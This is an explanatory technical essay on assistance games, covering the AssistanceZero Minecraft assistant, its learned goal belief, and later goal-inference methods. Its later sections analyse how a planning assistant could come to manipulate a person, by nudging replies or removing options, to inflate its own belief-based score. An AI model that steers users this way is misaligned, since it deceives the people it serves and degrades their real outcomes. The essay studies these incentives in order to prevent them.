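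Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at about $10^{400}$. Even the faster method of Malik and colleagues would have to store a value for every goal, which no computer could do. The houses in the game come from a much smaller collection that participants in an earlier Minecraft project built. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of them to fit and reserved a separate set for testing. Because real houses have regular walls and roofs, a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest.

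The reward depends on the edit distance $d(s,\theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid $s$ into the goal. If $s'$ is the grid after both players have acted, the reward is

$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta) = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

A correct block action therefore earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. The paper's printed formula reverses the two distances, which would reward mistakes, but the accompanying text gives the sign used here. Without discounting, an episode's rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so repeatedly placing and breaking the same block gains nothing overall, unlike the loop in the boat race.

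### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a human model and looked for the assistant's best response to it. The first human model was a network trained to imitate recorded players. They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly towards actions that led to more reward. PPO easily learned to build a house when the goal was visible, but the assistant hardly helped when the goal was hidden.

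Their explanation is that the reward is too noisy. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs in a certain cell. Placing it has an expected reward of 0.4, but 30% of the time the assistant receives −1. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly. Early in training, most of the assistant's block actions are wrong, so PPO most easily learns to leave blocks alone.

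A PPO assistant with memory built 0.0% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried 21 combinations of changes, including rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training term for choosing the right block type. The best combination built 7.2%. When they added a term that trained the same network to predict the goal, the figure fell to 2.8%. Learning to predict the house apparently did little to help a policy that did not use the prediction to plan.

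### Planning with a hidden goal

AssistanceZero separates the prediction of the goal from the choice of actions. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. This search requires the position that follows each move and the result at the end of the game. In an assistance game, the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on θ, so neither is available to the planner.

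AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate what is missing. The network takes the history $h$ of states and actions as input, keeps a running memory of it, and has four outputs, which researchers call heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each assistant action, as a first guess at what to do.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives probabilities for the ten block types in each cell of the finished house.
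- The human action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

Before each move, the program runs a number of simulations, and each one goes through these steps:

1. Starting from the present history, it selects an assistant action by a formula that balances estimated value against how little the search has explored that action.
2. It draws a human action from the human action head and works out the new grid from the rules of the game.
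3. It estimates the reward of this step by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is new to the search, adds that history to the tree and runs the network on it.
5. It passes the collected rewards and the value head's estimate back along the path, and updates the average value of every action on it.

The formula in the first step picks the action with the largest

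$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found for the action, $N$ is the number of times they tried it, $\pi$ is the policy head's probability, and $c$ is a constant, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the search has tried one action 15 times, with an average value of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.5, and another action once, with a value of 0.3 and a probability of 0.3. The first scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/16 = 0.725, and the second scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.9. The search tries the second action next, even though its average value is lower. After the simulations, the assistant picks its real action at random, with a higher probability for actions the search tried more often.

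Laidlaw and colleagues found it helpful to split action selection into two steps because there were so many possible actions. The search first picks a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then the cell and block type. They ran 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in tests, roughly as many as an older consumer graphics card could run while a person was playing.

### Losses and the training loop

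Training minimises a loss with five terms, averaged over the time steps:

$$\begin{aligned} L ={}& \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{search}}_t \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\hat V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \\ &+ \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a_{H,t} \mid h_t). \end{aligned}$$

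$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $G_t$ is the discounted reward that the pair collected from time $t$ onwards. The $\lambda$s set the relative weights of the terms.

| Term | What it trains the network to do | Source of the target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Match the action probabilities that the search produced | The search | 1 |
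| Value | Predict the reward still to come | Rewards that the simulator computed from θ | 0.01 |
| Goal | Give the true house a high probability | θ itself | 3 |
| Stability | Stay close to its earlier prediction for the same history | The network at the time of play | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | Predict the human's next action | The human model, which sees θ | 1 |

Laidlaw and colleagues added the stability term because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with this term and 18.1% without it, though the margins of error overlap. Memory mattered much more. Without it, the assistant's contribution was −0.6%, meaning its mistakes slightly outweighed its correct blocks.

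Each round of training begins by running 256 copies of the game in parallel for 64 steps each. In each copy, the simulator draws a house from the training set and shows it to the human model. The assistant chooses its actions by search, using the current network. The program stores the results in a buffer that holds up to 262,144 steps, then trains the network on 65,536 steps drawn from the buffer. A full run has 500 rounds, or about eight million steps of play. The simulator is written in Python and C and runs around 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

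The network never receives θ as an input, so in this respect the assistant has the same information as the robot in the original definition. The simulator, however, uses θ directly as the label for the goal head and to compute the rewards that the value head learns to predict. The human model can also see the house when it chooses its actions. None of this is available to the assistant after training, when it acts on the history alone.

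### Results with simulated humans

Laidlaw and colleagues evaluated the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training. In the table, human actions are the blocks the human model placed or broke, and the last column is the share of the house the assistant built.

| Human model | Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
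| Imitation | PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with planning | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation with planning | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

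With the imitation model as the human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, cut the human's actions from 200 to 158, and increased how much of the house was finished. The policy head did just as well without search at test time, so the advantage over PPO came from training rather than extra computation during play. The stronger human model combines imitation with planning and completes more of the house by itself. A new AssistanceZero assistant trained with this model still built 26% of the house.

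The two other assistants in the lower half of the table were trained in ways modeled on common methods for language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict the human's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes with the goal removed, much as a code-completion tool learns from finished programs. It acts only when it is confident about what the human will do next. The fine-tuned assistant started from the pretrained one and learned to copy an experienced player who had helped people build without seeing the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of fine-tuning settings but had only nine recorded sessions of that player, so this assistant is a fairly weak stand-in for a fine-tuned commercial language model.

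These results come from simulated partners of the same kind the assistant trained with. Woodward and colleagues' experiment had already shown that real people can be harder to interpret.

### The study with people

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a study with sixteen participants. Each received one house, shown in the game as a transparent blueprint, and built it five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. They did not know which assistant they were playing with, and none of the assistants, including the expert, had seen the house before.

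Participants rated overall helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, so participants clearly found AssistanceZero more helpful than the fine-tuned assistant. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when working alone.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one recorded case, it built the walls one block too high. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke others in the same layer. This is expected in an assistance game, because one correction can change the assistant's estimate for cells the human has not touched. The assistant received no reward during play, so it was not reacting to a penalty.

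The study is a good test of whether the assistant can infer a precise goal from a real person's actions. But the participants were copying a blueprint, so they knew exactly what the finished house should look like. People who ask for help with an essay or a program often work out what they want along the way, and the study doesn't cover that case.

### The safety claim

Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games "remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's performance depends on the true hidden reward, not on human feedback. An assistant that tricked the human into believing the house was finished would gain nothing, since the edit distance would stay the same. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that assistance games "could" remove these incentives.

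They also sketch a version for language models, in which the actions are chat messages, θ is a written task description, and a second language model judges whether the assistant has completed the task. They expect this version to create "less incentive for deception" rather than none.

The experiments measure helpfulness and do not test the safety claim. In the Minecraft game, no action can alter the goal grid or the program that computes the edit distance, so an assistant that would tamper with its reward given the chance would get the same scores as one that would not. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not train an assistant by RLHF, the method whose incentives they criticise. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single actions in this game, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements. The safety claim therefore rests on the theory of assistance games.

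### Later solvers

Since then, several groups have applied goal inference to language-model assistants, mostly without AssistanceZero's training loop. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that a fixed θ is the wrong model of a conversation. Someone planning a cake may ask for ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later rule out dairy. They replace θ with a set of goals in ordinary language that can change during the conversation. Their method, GOOD, prompts a language model to propose candidate sets of goals, drop the unlikely ones and rank the rest before the assistant acts or asks a question. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, it matched users' intentions better than baselines that did not track goals explicitly. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal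 or that it converges.

The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* also keeps a list of possible intentions, and uses a language model's estimate of the task reward to decide whether a question is worth asking. *MindZero* (2026) examines when to help in a grid game where a person assembles coloured blocks. A helper that waits too long is of little use, but one that commits early to the wrong goal can incur large penalties because it works against the person and then has to change course.

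In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a language model, without inferring a reward, to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games that they can solve with guarantees. In these games, the human's first action can reveal the goal completely without hindering the task. A short calculation finds an optimal pair of policies in time proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. Their example has two goals, both shapes made of blocks. Each goal needs at least one human action of its own, so the class excludes any game with more goals than human actions, including the Minecraft game,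 which has 20,000 actions and $10^{400}$ goals.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that repeats over many rounds. In each round the human sees a goal, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds. Their benchmark is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. They give learning algorithms for both players that approach at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of this benchmark as the number of rounds grows. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

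The running time is polynomial in the number of goals, which is efficient in theory but still infeasible for $10^{400}$ goals. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm. Unlike the robot in the original game, the assistant in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' work observes the shared reward after every round and learns from it.

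## The learned belief about the goal

AssistanceZero cannot apply Bayes' rule to each of $10^{400}$ goals, so its goal head takes the history as input and outputs a belief directly. An exact assistant gains nothing by misleading itself because its beliefs follow the laws of probability. AssistanceZero therefore keeps this protection only to the extent that its goal head's output also follows those laws.

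### Training on labelled histories

The simulated games produce many histories $h$, each labeled with the correct house $\theta$. For each history, the goal head $\hat p(\theta \mid h)$ receives a penalty of $-\log \hat p(\theta \mid h)$, which is smaller the more probability it gave the correct house.

Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why this kind of training leads to Bayesian predictions. Applied to the goal head, their argument splits the average penalty into two parts:

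$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(\theta \mid h)\big] = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta \mid h)\,\|\,\hat p(\theta \mid h)\big)\Big] + C.$$

Here $P(\theta \mid h)$ is the exact Bayesian belief, or posterior, and $C$ does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the network with the lowest possible penalty outputs the exact posterior for every history the simulator can produce. Müller and colleagues train their networks to make predictions from artificial datasets, but they note that scientists use nearly the same loss to infer the hidden parameters of simulations. AssistanceZero also infers a hidden parameter, in its case a house.

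Suppose the network cannot distinguish between 1,000 simulated histories, and in 700 of them the finished house has an oak block in a certain cell. A head that outputs 70% for oak has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an output of 50% and 0.76 for 90%. The simulator's choice of houses supplies the prior and the human model's behaviour supplies the likelihood, so nobody has to write either as a formula.

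The assistant's policy doesn't affect the correct belief about θ for a given history. The assistant chooses actions from the history without seeing θ, so the probability of its actions is the same for every goal and cancels out in Bayes' rule. Histories from an older version of the assistant therefore still have valid labels. The policy only determines which histories the network trains on.

The protection could survive if the simulator includes the rigged message channel from the diamond-and-rock example. Half of the histories with a rigged "diamond" message would carry the label "rock", and a head that gave "diamond" a high probability after such a message would incur a heavy penalty on those. Training would push it towards 50%, the answer that Bayes' rule gives. A head that minimised the loss would also satisfy conservation of expected evidence, so the argument from the exact game would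 hold for the simulator's prior and human model.

The goal head is trained only to give the true house a high probability, so predicting a house because it is easy to build doesn't reduce the loss. Some other systems train the belief partly on performance. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that blends a person's control inputs with a machine's. During joint training, performance gradients shape both its belief and its policy. This may improve the help people receive, but it means the belief isn't trained only for accuracy. Performance also has some influence on AssistanceZero's belief, because its four heads share most of their network and all five loss terms train the shared part.

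The goal head also simplifies the belief by predicting each cell separately. Suppose ten window cells are either all glass or all wood, with equal odds. The head can correctly assign each cell a 50% chance of glass, but multiplying those chances gives a probability of about 0.001 that all ten are glass, when the true probability is 0.5. This does no harm in the Minecraft game, because the edit distance is a sum over cells and so the expected reward depends only on the separate probabilities. The expected reward for finishing a matching set of windows would depend on the joint probability.

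### How accurate learned beliefs are

Laidlaw and colleagues cannot compare the goal head with the exact posterior, which is too large to compute. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained a network to predict a player's own hand from the history and used its predictions to search for better moves. The table gives average scores out of 25 and the time per game.

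| Cards per hand | No search | Search with exact belief | Search with learned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 s) | 24.48 (47 s) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 s) | 24.76 (42 s) |
| 7, with fewer hints | 23.67 | Ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 s) |

The learned belief delivered most of the benefit of the exact one and worked where the exact calculation was impossible. But it was less accurate than the exact belief, especially late in the game. Looking further ahead didn't always help. With five cards, simulating each game to the end scored 24.42, slightly worse than stopping after 16 steps. The belief network also failed completely in 0.1% of the games with full simulations, compared with 0.0083% with shorter ones.

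Hu and colleagues suspect that long simulations reach states the belief network rarely saw in training. Search is useful partly because it finds moves that the original policy undervalued and seldom tried, so it tends to reach states where the learned belief is least reliable. Hu and colleagues suggest retraining the belief network on games played with search. AssistanceZero does this in every round, because its training games come from its own search.

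Other errors will persist even with more training data. Müller and colleagues trained one of their networks on coin flips and found that it could not approximate the posterior when its input was all heads, because its architecture could not count identical inputs. They add that these networks can approximate the posterior poorly even for data that the prior covers, and that nobody yet understands when this happens.

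### The term that steadies the goal head

The simulator draws from a finite collection of houses, so the training loss is lowest when the goal head outputs the exact posterior for that collection, which gives zero probability to any house outside it. A useful goal head has to generalise to new houses, so the designer does not want it to reach that minimum by memorising the collection.

The training loop encourages memorising. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps, but each round covers only 64 of them, so the network trains on a house while the game in that house is still running. The buffer holds the last 16 rounds of 256 parallel games, which include at most about 500 different houses unless games finish early.

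Laidlaw and colleagues counter this with the stability term, which penalises the head for moving away from the prediction it made when it first processed a history. It made that prediction before training on that stretch of play, so it had less opportunity to memorise the answer. By the end of training, the stability term has ten times the weight of the goal term. This slows the head's convergence to the posterior but does not change what it converges to, because both terms would have the same minimum if the old predictions were exact.

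| | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the stability term | 77.5% ± 3.2 | 154 ± 9 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| Without it | 76.8% ± 2.6 | 167 ± 10 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |

The 7.1-point difference in the last column is about as large as the combined margin of error, so the term probably helps, but this test is not conclusive. It also measures helpfulness and does not directly measure the accuracy of the belief.

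### How the planner uses the belief

When AssistanceZero plans, it has to estimate the reward of each imagined step without knowing θ. Let $h'$ be the history after both players have acted in state $s$. The basic estimate averages the reward over the goal head's belief at $h'$:

$$\hat R(h, a_H, a_R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

In Minecraft, the reward splits into a part $R^H$ for the human's action and a part $R^R$ for the assistant's. For such games, Laidlaw and colleagues give a variant that uses the present belief for the assistant's part:

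$$\hat R(h, a_H, a_R) = \sum_\theta \Big[R^H(s, a_H; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h') + R^R(s, a_R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h)\Big].$$

Suppose again that the assistant is 70% sure about a block, with an expected reward of 0.4. The human is about to take one of two actions with equal probability. An exact belief would rise to 90% after one action and fall to 50% after the other. The first formula values the block at 0.8 or 0, depending on which human action the search draws, with an average of 0.4. The second gives 0.4 in both cases. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the second formula because it is less noisy.

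The two formulas agree on average because of conservation of expected evidence, which for a single step is

$$\sum_{a_H} P(a_H \mid h)\,P(\theta \mid h') = P(\theta \mid h).$$

In AssistanceZero, the human action head supplies the first factor and the goal head supplies the two beliefs. Nothing forces these outputs to be consistent with each other, because the heads have separate losses and the stability term compares two predictions for the same history rather than predictions for a history and its continuations.

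If the goal head output 90% and 70% in the example instead of 90% and 50%, the block's average value under the first formula would be 0.6. The human action head can cause a similar error even if the goal head is exact. If the action head gave the first action a probability of 80% instead of 50%, the average would be 0.64.

The second formula may also prevent the assistant from counting a block it imagines placing as evidence that the block is correct. During training, a competent assistant usually places blocks where it has good evidence, so its blocks tend to be correct. A network that remembers the history imperfectly could learn to treat those blocks as evidence about the house. Under the first formula, imagining a block would then raise the estimated reward for placing it. The second formula scores the block using the belief from before the assistant placed it. Laidlaw and colleagues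 do not test for this effect. The safeguard also covers only one step at a time, because the search scores later steps using the belief at histories it has imagined.

Researchers can test for conservation of expected evidence, which statisticians call the martingale property, without knowing the right answers. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had language models generate extra data points and then checked whether their average prediction had changed. The average should stay the same, because data generated by the model itself adds no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the property in some settings, and their predictions drifted over longer runs.

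*Martingale Score* (2025) uses a different test, which checks whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move. A Bayesian reasoner's starting belief should not predict this. Müller and colleagues ran a small check on one of their networks, which had trained on data from a known prior, and found that the spread of its predictions shrank slightly over the first few generated points and then settled. A similar test would suit the goal head. It would use the human action head to generate replies, then compare the average later belief with the present one.

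### The tower and the hut

A small example shows how a planner could come to prefer misleading itself. The equations allow this behaviour, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not report it.

The human is equally likely to have goal A or goal B. A tower is worth 10 under A and nothing under B, and a hut is worth 4 under either. If the assistant builds the tower at once, it gets 5 on average. If it first asks the human which goal they have, it can build the tower under A and the hut under B, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average. It can also nudge the human, but the human's reply to a nudge doesn't depend on the goal. The correct belief after a nudge is still 50% for each goal, so nudging and then building the tower has a true value of 5.

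Now suppose the goal head outputs 80% for A after any reply to the nudge. The planner scores the tower at 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it selects the nudge over the honest question. The human gets 5 on average instead of 7.

This can happen even if the planner has no concept of tampering, because it searches for high scores and an overconfident belief in a valuable goal produces one. The score inside the search now plays the role of an observed reward, and the nudge raises it by supplying a misleading input. Everitt and colleagues describe a related risk for agents whose reward function takes the agent's belief as its input. If the function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent may be able to game it by coming to hold them.

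Conservation of expected evidence would not be enough to rule this out. Suppose the replies are pure noise, but the goal head assigns 100% to A after half of them and 0% after the other half. Its average belief is still 50%, so it would pass a test of the average. The planner scores the nudge at 7, the same as asking, by averaging a tower worth 10 half the time and a hut worth 4 half the time. The true value is 4.5, because the tower is worth only 5 on average. The belief also has to be calibrated, meaning that goals assigned 80% are correct 80% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues' chess example has the same structure, with a learning process that keeps its average but attaches the wrong reward function to each case.

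Even errors that average zero can mislead a planner that has many options. Suppose there are 100 nudges, each truly worth 5, and the planner's score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 7.5 on average, which beats the honest question.

### What training corrects

In simulation, two parts of the training discourage the nudge. The value head learns from returns that the simulator computes from the true θ. A tower built after the nudge earns 10 in half of the games and 0 in the rest, so the value head learns that the history just after the nudge is worth 5. If the search stops there, it gives the nudge a score of 5, which is less than the score for asking.

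But the search uses the value head only at the point where it stops. If it continues far enough to simulate building the tower, it takes the reward for that step from the goal head, which gives 8. The first simulation of the nudge then returns 5, and later ones can return 8. If the human's reply is the same each time and every later simulation builds the tower, the average exceeds 7 after four simulations.

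The labels provide a more direct correction. If the planner uses the nudge during training, those games enter the buffer with goal A in half of them and goal B in the other half. Reporting 80% for A then has an average penalty of 0.92, against 0.69 for reporting 50%, so training moves the belief back toward 50%. The policy head is not trained on labels of θ. It learns to copy the search, including its mistakes, until the other heads improve.

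This process is better at correcting overestimates than underestimates. A planner that overrates the nudge will try it and generate the data that reveal the error. If the planner underrates an honest question, it may rarely ask and gather little evidence that asking is worthwhile. Like AlphaZero, AssistanceZero adds random noise to its choices at the start of each search, so it tries some actions it would otherwise neglect.

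After training, the assistant no longer receives labels or returns, so an overestimate can persist. This is most likely in histories unlike those from the simulator, such as ones with a kind of reply that the human model never gives or a communication channel that the simulator lacks. The value head is a weak safeguard in these histories because it shares most of its network with the goal head, so both may make the same error. Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants on new houses, paired them with human models absent from their training, and paired one assistant with real people. These tests covered some unfamiliar situations, but none added a new communication channel or measured the accuracy of the assistant's beliefs.

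Turning off search after training might reduce the risk with little loss of helpfulness, since in simulation the assistant was just as helpful using the policy head alone. Without search, the assistant no longer looks for actions that the goal head overrates in a new situation, although the policy head may still have learned bad behavior during training.

### Planning without later beliefs

A simpler way to remove the incentive for the nudge is to score every plan with the assistant's current belief. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers may be tempted to do this when coding a direct learning agent, but that it produces a different agent. The tower then scores 5 under the current belief of 50%, whether the assistant builds it at once, after asking or after the nudge. This removes the assistant's reason to influence its later belief, but also its reason to seek information about the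 goal. It would still update its belief if the human volunteered the answer.

Another shortcut, called QMDP, assumes that the planner will know everything after the current step. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, include it among their baselines. The helper in *MindZero* uses a formula of this type. It computes the value of each action for every possible goal and averages those values, weighted by its present belief:

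$$Q(a) = \sum_i p_i\,V(a \mid g_i).$$

In the tower example, QMDP scores any harmless first move at 7, because it assumes the goal will be known after that move. Asking therefore scores no higher than nudging or doing nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting scores 6.65 and building the tower scores 5, so the planner could keep waiting for information that never comes. This matters less in *MindZero*, where the helper watches a person whose movements keep providing evidence about the goal.

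Hu and colleagues' search avoids both problems to some extent. It draws possible hands from the learned belief at the current point in the game and keeps each hand fixed while it simulates the rest of the game. An assistant could similarly draw A or B at the start of each simulation, have the human model act on that goal, and use the same goal to score the result. A tower after the nudge would then score 10 in half of the simulations and 0 in the rest, regardless of what the goal head would have predicted from the later history.

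| How the planner scores plans | Tower at once | Ask, then build | Nudge, then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief at every later history | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Learned belief that is wrong after the nudge | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Present belief throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Goal assumed known after the first step | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Goals drawn once from the present belief | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The last method matches the exact scores in this example, but it still depends on the current belief being accurate. It would also be harder to use in Minecraft. Because the goal head predicts each cell separately, a house drawn from it could mix features of several houses. The planner would have to run the human model with a different house in each simulation, instead of using a single prediction of the human's next action.

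For smaller problems, designers can keep Bayes' rule. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes an assistant that makes proposals to a user and tracks a belief about the user's hidden parameters. It approximates the possible parameters with a finite grid and updates its belief exactly on that grid. Chattopadhayay and Halder run a similar calculation outside a language model and give the model only the resulting probabilities, without the history. In their two test environments, this agent got better results and had better-calibrated beliefs than six alternatives, including a language model that tracked its beliefs in words.

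Neither method can list $10^{400}$ houses. On problems they can handle, the beliefs they compute satisfy conservation of expected evidence by construction, but only under the designer's model of how people respond.

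## The human model and evidence the assistant has influenced

The assistant's belief about θ depends on the likelihood, which comes from its human model. The assistant never observes θ, so it can't check that likelihood against what people wanted, even by watching more people.

Suppose an assistant watches many people choose between two blocks, and half of them choose block A. Under one human model, people usually pick the block they want most, while under another they usually save that block for later. If equal numbers of people want each block, both models predict an even split, so the assistant can't tell them apart by watching more choices. The models still lead to opposite conclusions about which block each person wants, so the designer has to decide which model is right.

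Laidlaw and colleagues knew each player's goal in their Minecraft recordings because they told each player which house to build. Logs of ordinary users don't include the user's goal. One substitute is a language model's summary of what each user seemed to want. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used such summaries for 384,336 conversations with ChatGPT. If the assistant had talked a user into a different goal, the summary would probably describe the new one.

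### The removed blocks

The Boltzmann model assumes that each action is the person's own choice from a known set of options, and that better actions are exponentially more likely. An assistant using this model still interprets what it observes as evidence of the person's preferences, even if it has threatened them, taken options away or altered their message.

Suppose a person normally picks block A 90% of the time under goal A and 10% of the time under goal B, and the assistant considers the two goals equally likely. The assistant removes all the other blocks, and the person picks A. A learner that ignores the removal calculates

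$$P(\text{goal A} \mid \text{picks A}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

But with nothing else to pick, the person would take A under either goal. A correct learner therefore uses a likelihood of 1 for both:

$$P(\text{goal A} \mid \text{picks A, others removed}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5.$$

The first learner's belief rises to 90% every time the assistant removes the blocks, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

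*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that are wrong about a person's options. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. If the robot assumes the shopper compared both packets, it infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices. In simulations on small grids, such errors often left the robot's behaviour unchanged, but some made it much worse. The worst cases occurred when the best option was unavailable to the person and the robot both missed some of the person's real options and assumed some that they didn't have.

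Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these errors do no harm on average. The proof requires that the person would make the same choice from either set, and that the two sets are as likely to be swapped as not. The case of the removed blocks meets neither condition. A person with goal B would have chosen differently, and the errors aren't random because the assistant decides which options disappear.

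The correct learner stays at 50% because a fully controlled action carries no information about the person. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, proves more generally that an observer learns nothing about a person's reward from their behaviour if a manipulator can make the person behave in any way it likes and its choice doesn't depend on what the person wants. Ward adds that even the possibility of manipulation can cause a loss of information. In the block example, if there is an even chance that somebody removed the other blocks out of sight, the pick has a probability of 0.95 under goal A and 0.55 under goal B, so the belief in goal A should rise only to 63%.

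### When steering pays

Whether an assistant has a reason to remove the blocks depends on how it predicts the person's response and how it interprets that response. Suppose it will build one of two structures after watching the person choose. Structure A is worth 10 to a person with goal A, structure B is worth 6 to a person with goal B, and the wrong structure is worth nothing.

If the assistant leaves the blocks alone, the person picks A half of the time, and the assistant then builds structure A, with an expected worth of 9. The other half of the time it builds structure B, with an expected worth of 5.4. The average is 7.2. If the assistant removes the other blocks, it learns nothing, and its best option is to build structure A, with an expected worth of 5. The table shows how different assistants would score the removal.

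| Assistant's model of the person after the removal | Predicted chance of picking A | Belief in goal A after the pick | Planner's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and interpretation both correct | 100% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction and interpretation both ignore the removal | 50% | 90% | 7.2 | 5 |
| Prediction correct, interpretation ignores the removal | 100% | 90% | 9 | 5 |

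In the second row, the assistant uses one wrong model both to predict the person's choice and to interpret it. The assistant will be misled if the blocks disappear, but it sees no gain in removing them because it expects the choice to go either way. Removing the blocks scores the same as leaving them alone, so if removal took even a small effort, it would be the worse option. In the third row, the assistant knows that the person will pick A and that it will take this as evidence for goal A. Removing the blocks then scores 9, so the assistant gains by steering the person's choice.

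Using a single model prevents the assistant from favouring a particular conclusion, but the assistant can still overestimate how informative an intervention is, as with the noisy replies in the tower example. Under a model in which people under pressure always reveal their goal, the planner would score pressure at 8 and prefer it to watching.

This distinction fits the framework of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the same learning rule can be safe for one agent and riggable for another. In their example, the rule of adopting a parent's answer was uninfluenceable when the parents were sure to agree, but riggable when the agent knew they would differ. Reading every choice as free is likewise uninfluenceable for an assistant that expects choices to be free, but riggable for one that can foresee forced choices, so better predictions can make a bad interpretation more dangerous.

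Developers may produce this combination by accident, because prediction is easier to learn than interpretation when logs record what users did next but not what they wanted. In AssistanceZero, the human action head (prediction) and the goal head (interpretation) learn from the same simulated games. If both were fully accurate for those games, they would agree, and the assistant would be in one of the first two rows. If a developer later retrained only the human action head on recordings of real users, the assistant could move to the third row.

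Watching can also lose its advantage over steering as the assistant learns. Ward proposes to discourage manipulation by having agents assume that all humans have similar goals, which makes people's free choices more valuable to observe. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the choice-set paper, objected in a comment that this is at best temporary, because the agent eventually learns what it can and no longer needs the information. Similarly, in the block example, an assistant that is already 95% sure of goal A will build structure A whatever the person picks. Watching is then worth 9.5, the same as building at once, so the assistant loses nothing by interfering.

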